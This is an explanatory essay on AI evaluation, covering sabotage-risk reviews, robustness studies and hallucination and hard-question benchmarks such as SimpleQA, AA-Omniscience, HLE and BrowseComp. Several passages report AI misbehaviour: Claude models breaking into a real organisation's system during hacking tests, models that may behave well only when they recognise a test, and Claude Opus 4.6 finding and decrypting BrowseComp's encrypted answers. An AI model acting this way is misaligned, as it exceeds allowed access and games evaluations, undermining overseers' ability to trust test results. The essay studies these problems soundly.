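A lack of reported failures is good evidence only about failures that people would notice. In March, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

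By then, an early version of the same model had already broken into a real organisation's computer system, and nobody knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such break-ins by Claude models, all during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. These break-ins don't contradict METR's evidence, which concerned public use, but they show that a serious failure can go unnoticed for months even when the company has a full record of it.

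Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts it had missed, and found the fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

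The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first, and finding the known incidents again was a useful check on it. But four incidents are too few to show that a search is thorough. If a search catches each incident with probability d, it finds all four with probability d⁴, which is still 5% when d is 0.47. So finding all four lets us be 95% confident only that the search catches at least about half of such incidents. A search can also do worse on unknown incidents, because its designers know what the known ones look like.

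### Does robustness come with high scores?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) makes a case that models that have mastered a task can also cope with unfamiliar versions of it. If that is right, a saturated benchmark is better news than the arguments above suggest. The paper defines robustness as giving the same answer to inputs that mean the same thing.

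Nine open models each answered 100 examples from each of six datasets, with every example given in 24 versions. The versions combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four solved examples, three levels of random noise in the text (including none) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers were the same.

Robustness closely tracked the score, which explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where a model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, all nine models scored between 95% and 97% and were robust on 81% to 94% of the reviews. If each model's errors had been spread randomly across the versions, it would have been robust on only 33% to 54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are already reliable on many older tasks, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring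 robustness separately.

This is good evidence that a high score on such a task does not depend on one lucky wording, but weaker evidence that any particular model can be trusted. One of the models was robust on 81% of the IMDB reviews, which means that its answer changed at least once on almost a fifth of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, two OpenAI models scored a point apart, but the larger was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller on only 56%. Measuring robustness separately is therefore especially useful on a saturated benchmark, because it can reveal differences that no longer appear in the scores.

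A consistent answer can still be wrong. A program that calls a white dog a cat in all 24 versions of a photo would count as perfectly robust on that photo. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use results from a benchmark of questions about tables, which measures robustness by how little a model's score on each example varies. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score of 14 models, at 4%, and the highest robustness, because it nearly always failed. In their own experiments, the link between consistency and performance remained when they counted only consistently correct answers, so cases like this don't undo the overall trend, but consistency alone doesn't rule out confident errors.

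The study also covers only small changes that don't alter a question's meaning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks, changes of meaning or models that use tools, and they tested no closed models. Their result gives some reassurance about f_tested in the earlier formula but none about f_untested.

Miller and colleagues found that models that did well on SQuAD did much worse on questions about Amazon reviews. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones would probably handle such a change better. But evaluators know that only because someone has since thought to test it.

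### Low risk, on weak evidence

AI companies make a similar inference when they test whether their models are misaligned, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats known and unknown misalignment separately. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe misalignment that shows in most situations is "very unlikely". It supports the second claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how the company trained the current models, and its test results. From each argument alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together the arguments can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. For example, if the company's methods can't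 detect a certain kind of misalignment, both its test results and its good experience with earlier models are less reassuring.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on the report alone. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

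It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject much of the evidence for it, but the two are compatible. Suppose that, before any tests, the probability of a serious problem is q. The tests would detect the problem with probability d, and they never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a problem is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

If the probability of a problem is 10% before testing and the tests detect nine problems out of ten, a clean result lowers that probability to about 1%. If they detect only three out of ten, it is still about 7%. For a given starting probability, how much a clean result lowers it depends entirely on the detection rate. The METR reviewers doubted that this rate was high, but thought the risk was low for other reasons.

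Nobody has a good way to measure d for misalignment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Anthropic acknowledges in its own report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass, so d could be lowest for the models that most need catching. The METR reviewers think the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and that reason will carry less weight as models improve.

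## Measuring whether a model knows what it does not know

Ordinary accuracy scores do not measure whether a model admits that it is unsure. On TriviaQA and the open version of Natural Questions, which leaves out the questions without an answer, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A wrong guess loses no points and guesses are sometimes right, so a model that always guesses will tend to score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that admits its ignorance. To tell the two apart, a test has to score abstention, or declining to answer, differently from a mistake.

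### Unanswerable questions and calibration

SQuAD 2.0, an early attempt, includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer, and a system gets credit on these only if it returns nothing. This penalises a system that always answers, but it tests reading more than self-knowledge, because whether a passage contains an answer doesn't depend on which system reads it. A system can therefore learn the typical signs of an unanswerable question, such as a negation, without being able to tell what it knows. When there is no passage, the right response depends on which facts the model has learned, and these can differ between models.

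Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 75% sure of each of 100 answers, about 75 of them will be right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models estimate the probability that a statement was true. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), they found that models trained with more computing power were better calibrated.

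Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful answers. A model may give sensible probabilities when asked and still state doubtful answers as flatly as certain ones. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors.

### Does grading sustain hallucination?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

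Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. To estimate how many facts of this kind a model has missed, they use Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. They prove that a model whose probabilities match those of its training text will be wrong at roughly that rate or higher. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

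Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues think the errors persist because developers also want high benchmark scores. Suppose a model's best answer has probability q of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, giving that answer earns q points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions a reply that admits ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised hallucination tests can offset this, so they want the popular benchmarks to change how they grade.

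The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that it explains how real models behave. Human ratings can also encourage bluffing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that models learn to satisfy this preference. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's graphs showing that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and worse afterwards, which is consistent with either explanation.

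Models facing similar incentives also behave very differently. Right-or-wrong benchmarks dominated the field for both OpenAI and Anthropic, but in a 2024 test by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 1% of the questions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%. So a developer can produce a model that abstains often before the benchmarks change, though it may lose some points on them.

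A further objection is that a model could guess in tests and abstain in ordinary use, as people do. A student who bluffs in an exam usually wouldn't make up a phone number when a friend asks for one. Kalai and colleagues reply that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while language models are always in "test-taking" mode. Their reply is plausible, but their proof doesn't cover how training carries over from one situation to another.

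### How sure a model should be before it answers

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school and university entrance exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −p. A model that is right with probability q then expects to earn

q − (1 − q) × p

by answering. This is above 0, and so better than abstaining, only if

q > p / (1 + p)

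| Penalty p | Answer only if more than this sure |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule the other way round. They would tell the model in each question how sure it has to be, and set the penalty to match. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). (They give the penalty for 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

If the question states the confidence threshold, a single model can do best at every setting. If the evaluator keeps the penalty for mistakes secret, a cautious model scores worse when the penalty is low and a bold one when it is high, even if both have learned the same facts. Stating the threshold also lets the evaluator check whether the model abstains more and makes fewer mistakes when the threshold rises from 50% to 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioural calibration.

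### SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA at OpenAI in 2024, when they already considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated. It contains 4,326 short questions and supplies no documents. One asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appeared (KVOS-TV). The people who wrote the questions had to follow strict rules:

- Each question must have a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the question has to ask for the city or the company.
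- The answer must not change over time. A question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season.
- Someone must have been able to answer the question by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data have no advantage.
- The question must be hard. Writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

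A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting sources came from at least two websites.

As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers as not matching the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The grader had wrongly rejected 15, and the third person had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 revealed faults in the dataset, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying distance. Wei and colleagues therefore estimate that about 3% of the dataset is faulty, which would put the highest achievable score near 97%. The estimate could be too low, because this check can't find an error that all three people copied from the same unreliable page.

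A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the men's 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, however tentative the wording. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two.

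The table shows six of the eight models they tested. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the score with a penalty of 1, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
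| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 9 points on accuracy but loses by 15 points when the penalty is 1. The two are level when

38.2 − 60.8p = 28.9 − 36.1p

which gives p ≈ 0.38. So anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even half as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer Claude. With a penalty of 1, a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 0 and beat all eight models.

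A model that declines many questions may not be declining the ones it would get wrong. Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters of the questions and was still right on only 21% of those it tried. To find out whether it declined the right ones, an evaluator would have to make it answer the questions it declined and compare its accuracy on the two groups.

Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In terms of counts, it is

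F = 2 × correct / (attempted + all questions)

This score still rewards guessing. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, with probability q, adds 2 to the numerator, so guessing raises the score on average whenever q is above F/2, where F is the current score. For GPT-4o, that threshold is about 19%, lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give when they warn about guessing. The threshold is lowest for the weakest models, which should abstain most often.

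"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" tested calibration on the SimpleQA benchmark in two ways. The first was to ask models for a confidence percentage with each answer. Models were right more often when they reported higher confidence, but they consistently overstated it. The second was to ask each question 100 times and count how often the most common answer came up. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched the chance that the answer was right. The consistency of the model's answers was therefore a good guide to their accuracy, yet it still answered 48% of the questions incorrectly.

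### Cleaning up SimpleQA

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that SimpleQA was repetitive. For example, 119 of its questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, reduced it to 1,000 questions:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
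| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting or ambiguous sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 |

Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. This is much more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Haas and colleagues had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. Selecting this way tends to pick out questions with wrong reference answers as well as hard questions.

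The grading also changed. The reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and the new grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. If a response lists several possible answers without choosing one, it now counts as "not attempted" instead of "incorrect".

The cleaning and looser grading raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4, and removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6. Scores on SimpleQA Verified therefore depend partly on how hard its builders decided to make it.

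The main measure is still the F-score, which makes a cautious model look worse than a score that penalizes wrong answers would. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 36% of the questions, getting 19.2% of the full set right and 16.3% wrong. Its F-score of 28.3 placed it seventh of 13 models, but it would have come fourth with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer.

### HalluLens: short answers, long answers and things that don't exist

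*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from outdated knowledge. If a model's training text ends in 2023 and it says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, it is wrong today but consistent with what it learned. Bang and colleagues call an answer a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training text or the user's input. They assume that the training text includes Wikipedia and base their questions on it.

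HalluLens has three new tests. One generates 5,000 new short questions each time it runs, so models can't memorise them. Another has the model write at least a paragraph on a subject, such as the effects of a cyclone on the island of Réunion, then splits the response into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. The third uses questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, to see whether the model describes them anyway.

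| Measure (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions declined | 4.1 | 56.8 |
| Short questions answered correctly, out of all | 52.6 | 31.6 |
| Wrong answers, out of short questions attempted | 45.2 | 26.8 |
| Claims in long responses that Wikipedia supports | 71.0 | 56.9 |
| Invented things treated as real | 42.3 | 6.9 |

The questions about invented things are useful because every model should respond to them in the same way, and nobody needs a reference answer. *PhantomBench* (2026), a newer test of this kind, reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare real ones. If models reacted to invented names in some special way, the questions would be of little interest.

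A model can also pass for the wrong reason. Google's Gemma models declined to describe invented medicines, but they also declined to discuss real ones. A Claude model, by contrast, described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could say with confidence. The test can only count that reply as a failure, although its second half is at least a partial warning.

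### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalizes wrong answers in its main score. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models are told that admitting they don't know is better than being wrong. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and an abstention or partly correct answer scores 0. The average is multiplied by 100 to give a final score between −100 and 100.

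At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but scored below 0 because it so often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, calculated by dividing wrong answers by all responses that weren't fully correct. It measures how often the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. In *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues instead divide wrong answers by all attempts, which measures how often the model's answers are wrong. A hallucination rate therefore means little without its formula. GPT-4o answers 60.8% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, which gives a rate of 98% by the first formula and 61% by the second.

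The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. The benchmark now has 3,000 private questions and a separate public sample. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same at launch, so there was no sign that models had memorised the public ones.

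As of early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. The rise in accuracy from 39% to 79% in about a year probably understates the progress, because most models score lower on the new version than on the old one.

The two figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67). That is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, so it still often guesses when it doesn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, which range from 64 to 67, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8% because it rarely gives a wrong answer, even though it doesn't know much.

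Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its overall index of model intelligence, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinated responses (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since a widely used ranking now rewards abstention. But under this formula, a model can score slightly lower after learning a new answer, even if it makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines nine. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%, and it earns 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 index points. If it then learns the answer to one of the nine, its hallucination rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, and it earns 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00. The effect is tiny, but it shows why hallucination rates are hard to compare between models with different accuracy.

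SimpleQA is now saturated for models with a search tool, which get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, as Haas and colleagues report. Without search, the best model had an F-score of only 55.6 in September 2025, and in 2026 three DeepSeek base models still ranged from 28% to 55%. Those scores are far from both saturation and stagnation. But the best models have since improved so much on AA-Omniscience that they are probably much closer to SimpleQA's ceiling too.

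### From short answers to long ones

SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and most of HalluLens deal with short facts or short prompts about a single thing. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones. HalluLens gives reason to doubt that it is, since GPT-4o was wrong more often than Llama 3.1 405B on short questions but had a larger share of supported claims in its long responses.

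This comparison isn't entirely fair, because Llama declined more than half of the short questions, probably the harder ones, but only 9% of the long prompts. Bang and colleagues also left the most obscure subjects out of the long test. Still, someone who used hallucination rates on short questions to choose a model for writing reports would have chosen the worse of the two.

Google's FACTS Leaderboard measures four kinds of factual accuracy separately, including how closely a model's answers follow a document it has been given. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that when the leaderboard was released, even the best models got about a third of the facts wrong, and that the pattern of errors varied greatly by task.

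Long answers also allow more ways to express doubt. Someone who knows only that Kalai's birthday is in autumn can say so, which is more useful than a guess at the date or silence. A test with three grades can't score such an answer well, and Kalai and colleagues call the choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

A search tool would supply most of these short facts, but abstention would still matter. A model has to detect that it lacks a fact in order to search for it, and it may still have to abstain if the search finds nothing.

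### What a wrong answer costs

No single penalty suits every use. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, but a wrong drug dose can be far worse. Wei and colleagues call the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1 but suggest that a later version might use 0.5. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

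If a benchmark reports accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, readers can apply a penalty of their own. With accuracy a and hallucination rate h (by Jackson and colleagues' formula), a model answers a share h × (1 − a) of the questions wrongly, so its score is

a − p × h × (1 − a)

Fable 5.2 scores about 79 − 12p points, where p is the penalty for a wrong answer. A hypothetical cautious model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would score 60 − 1.6p. Fable scores higher for any penalty below about 1.8. At a penalty of 9, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% sure, the cautious model scores about 46 and Fable scores −29.

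That comparison assumes that Fable would guess just as often if the instructions stated the higher penalty. The instructions in AA-Omniscience say that a wrong answer is worse than none, but not how much worse. If told to answer only when at least 90% sure, Fable might decline most of the questions it now gets wrong, or it might keep guessing. Testing the same model at several stated thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would show which it does.

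## Harder questions, fresh questions and tasks in place of questions

AA-Omniscience takes away points for wrong answers, but it still consists of short factual questions. Other builders have changed what they ask. They have taken three routes, each aimed at a different weak premise in the argument from a score to an ability:

- Harder questions leave less room for shortcuts, because a familiar sentence or a lucky guess won't supply the answer.
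- Fresh questions have answers that changed recently or lie buried in the web, so a model is less likely to have learned them in training.
- Tasks, such as fixing a bug in a real program, are closer than trivia to what people use models for.

Harder questions, fresh questions and tasks all make grading more difficult. Few people can check the answer to a very hard question, the answers to fresh questions go out of date, and the software that checks a bug fix can contain errors.

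### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues asked experts in biology, physics and chemistry to write multiple-choice questions that outsiders couldn't answer even with Google. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the right field got 65% of the 448 questions right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

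Most evaluators use a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Two experts answered each of these correctly, and most of the people from outside the field got it wrong. Requiring both experts to be right removes many questions with wrong reference answers, because two people who hadn't written the question had to arrive at the same answer as its author. The selection depended only on how people answered, so no particular model's weaknesses shaped it.

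GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out in November 2023. OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which is 7.6 points below a perfect score. With 198 questions, the standard error at that level is about 1.9 points, so two models must differ by about five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In May 2026 *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still called Diamond "a meaningful discriminator" for the best systems, which seems inconsistent with these numbers.

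### Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, instead used models to filter questions. Their *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. The submission system tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if they could answer it. Of about 70,000 attempts, roughly 13,000 reached human reviewers. Early model scores ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%.

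HotpotQA's builders did much the same in 2018, when they took their test questions from those that one model had failed to answer confidently and correctly. In both cases, this procedure largely explains the low first scores. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and that the two halves are unrelated. If a builder deletes everything that A can answer, A scores 0% on what remains and B scores 50%, although they are equally good. The questions that real models can answer overlap more, so the difference would be smaller, but a model used to filter a test is still at a disadvantage against one that wasn't.

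The filter also collects questions with wrong reference answers. A model that answers such a question correctly gets marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes. If a share e of the submissions is faulty, nearly all the faulty ones pass, and a share p of all submissions passes, then the share of faulty questions after the filter is about

e / p

Of the roughly 70,000 attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), about 13,000, or 19%, stumped the models and went to human review. If only 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer and all of those stumped the models, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would be faulty. Reviewers would have to find them, but according to Phan and colleagues, they didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

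The formula also implies that this way of building a test gets worse as models get better. If models can answer 90% of the submissions, p falls to at most about 10% to 15%, and the same 5% of submissions with mistakes make up a third to a half of those that pass. Builders can compensate only by making fewer mistakes or checking much more carefully.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of questions that contributors wrote for a workshop, has a looser filter and more checks. It kept a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Contributors had to write out a full solution, and several found mistakes in their own questions while doing so. After the evaluation, contributors rechecked their questions that no model had solved, where the formula predicts the most faults. A check by somebody other than the question's author would be better still. Many contributors also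 revised questions after seeing the models' replies, even when the question had already passed. Such revisions can remove an ambiguity, but they can also fit the question more closely to the weaknesses of those five models.

### How many of the exam's answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting milliseconds, and theory predicts that it would be neither a gas nor especially inert.

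FutureHouse used its own AI agent as well as human experts, and an answer that contradicts the literature isn't necessarily wrong, since papers can be wrong too. Phan and colleagues responded with their own audit and found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. So part of the difference between the two audits' results comes from how much disagreement each required.

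In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts, several models and an internal team at Alibaba checked each question, its answer and its explanation. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These counts make HLE look worse than it is as a test, because many revisions concern only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Readers can calculate the share of questions that matter for scoring from the results, which cover the text-only part of HLE.

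| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

(The last two columns cover only questions where the problem or the answer changed.)

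GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions and 10 on the whole set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 10/38 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. This share is close to FutureHouse's estimate, although the two teams used different methods and FutureHouse looked at only two subjects.

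After correction, the revised questions were also no harder than the rest. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with about 40% of the others. We would expect this if many of the revised questions had passed the original filter because their original answers were wrong rather than because they were difficult. But the corrected answers may also have shifted towards those models tend to give, because models proposed some of the corrections and helped check others. Human experts made the final decisions, but they could see the models' work.

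A quarter of the questions need repair, so a perfect model might score only 75% to 80% on the original exam, including the occasional answer that matches an incorrect answer key. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists for the exam is 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5. Comparing that score with 100% makes the remaining gap look nearly twice as large as it is.

HLE's builders have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led it in October with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but they scored 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half, so obscure facts account for most of their errors.

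### Answers that change and answers that are hard to find

Hard questions get into training text as easily as simple ones. Scale Labs explains that HLE's builders keep some questions private so they can periodically check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Another approach is to ask about events that happened after the model was trained.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years, and some have answers that change within a year. The rest contain a false premise, such as an event that never happened, and a model has to point this out to get credit. Under the stricter of two grading rules, GPT-4 got under 30% right from memory and more than 75% when given search results.

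FreshQA's reference answers need continual updates, or they will go out of date, as Jiang and colleagues found in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. But these updates mean that a score from 2023 and a score from 2026 are based on different answers. FreshQA can therefore compare models tested in the same week, but it is poorly suited to tracking progress over years.

OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (2025) tests models that can search the web. Its 1,266 questions have fixed answers. The writers made these hard to find by starting from a fact and describing it through individually vague clues. One question asks for a conference paper from between 2018 and 2023 whose first author had studied at Dartmouth and whose fourth author had studied at the University of Pennsylvania. Anyone given the title can check it in a few minutes, but finding it could mean looking up authors for thousands of papers.

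People who hadn't written the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. When they found an answer, it matched the reference 86% of the time. Some of the other 14% of answers may also be valid, since a writer who starts from one paper can't be sure that no other paper fits the clues.

BrowseComp's writers also filtered out questions that the models of the day could answer. In April 2025, GPT-4o with a search tool scored 1.9%, while Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained on similar tasks, scored 51.5%. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6.

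A model that searches the web can also find pages that quote the test questions along with their answers. In a closed-book test, such a page does harm only if it appeared before the model's training, but a model with a search tool can read a page posted yesterday. BrowseComp's builders had encrypted the dataset to prevent this. In March 2026 Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6, after long, fruitless searches, guessed that its question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answers and wrote code to decrypt them. This worked on two questions, and the model found plain-text answers to a few others.

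These few cases hardly change a score on 1,266 questions. But evaluators can block only the pages they know contain answers, and models that search better are more likely to find the others, so the leak favours the models that the test is supposed to rate highest.

### Work in place of answers

Scale Labs acknowledges that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Testing whether a model can do research or write software requires giving it those tasks.

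The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis shows how far evaluators have moved in this direction. The company updated this combined score to version 5 in October 2026. It now lists GPQA Diamond, the full HLE and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) as legacy tests. The new index has nine parts:

| Test | What the model does | Size | Weight | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces documents and other files for office work | 91 | 15% | 1812 (Elo) |
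| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out steps in business software | 657 | 5% | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long PDFs | 100 | 5% | 33% |
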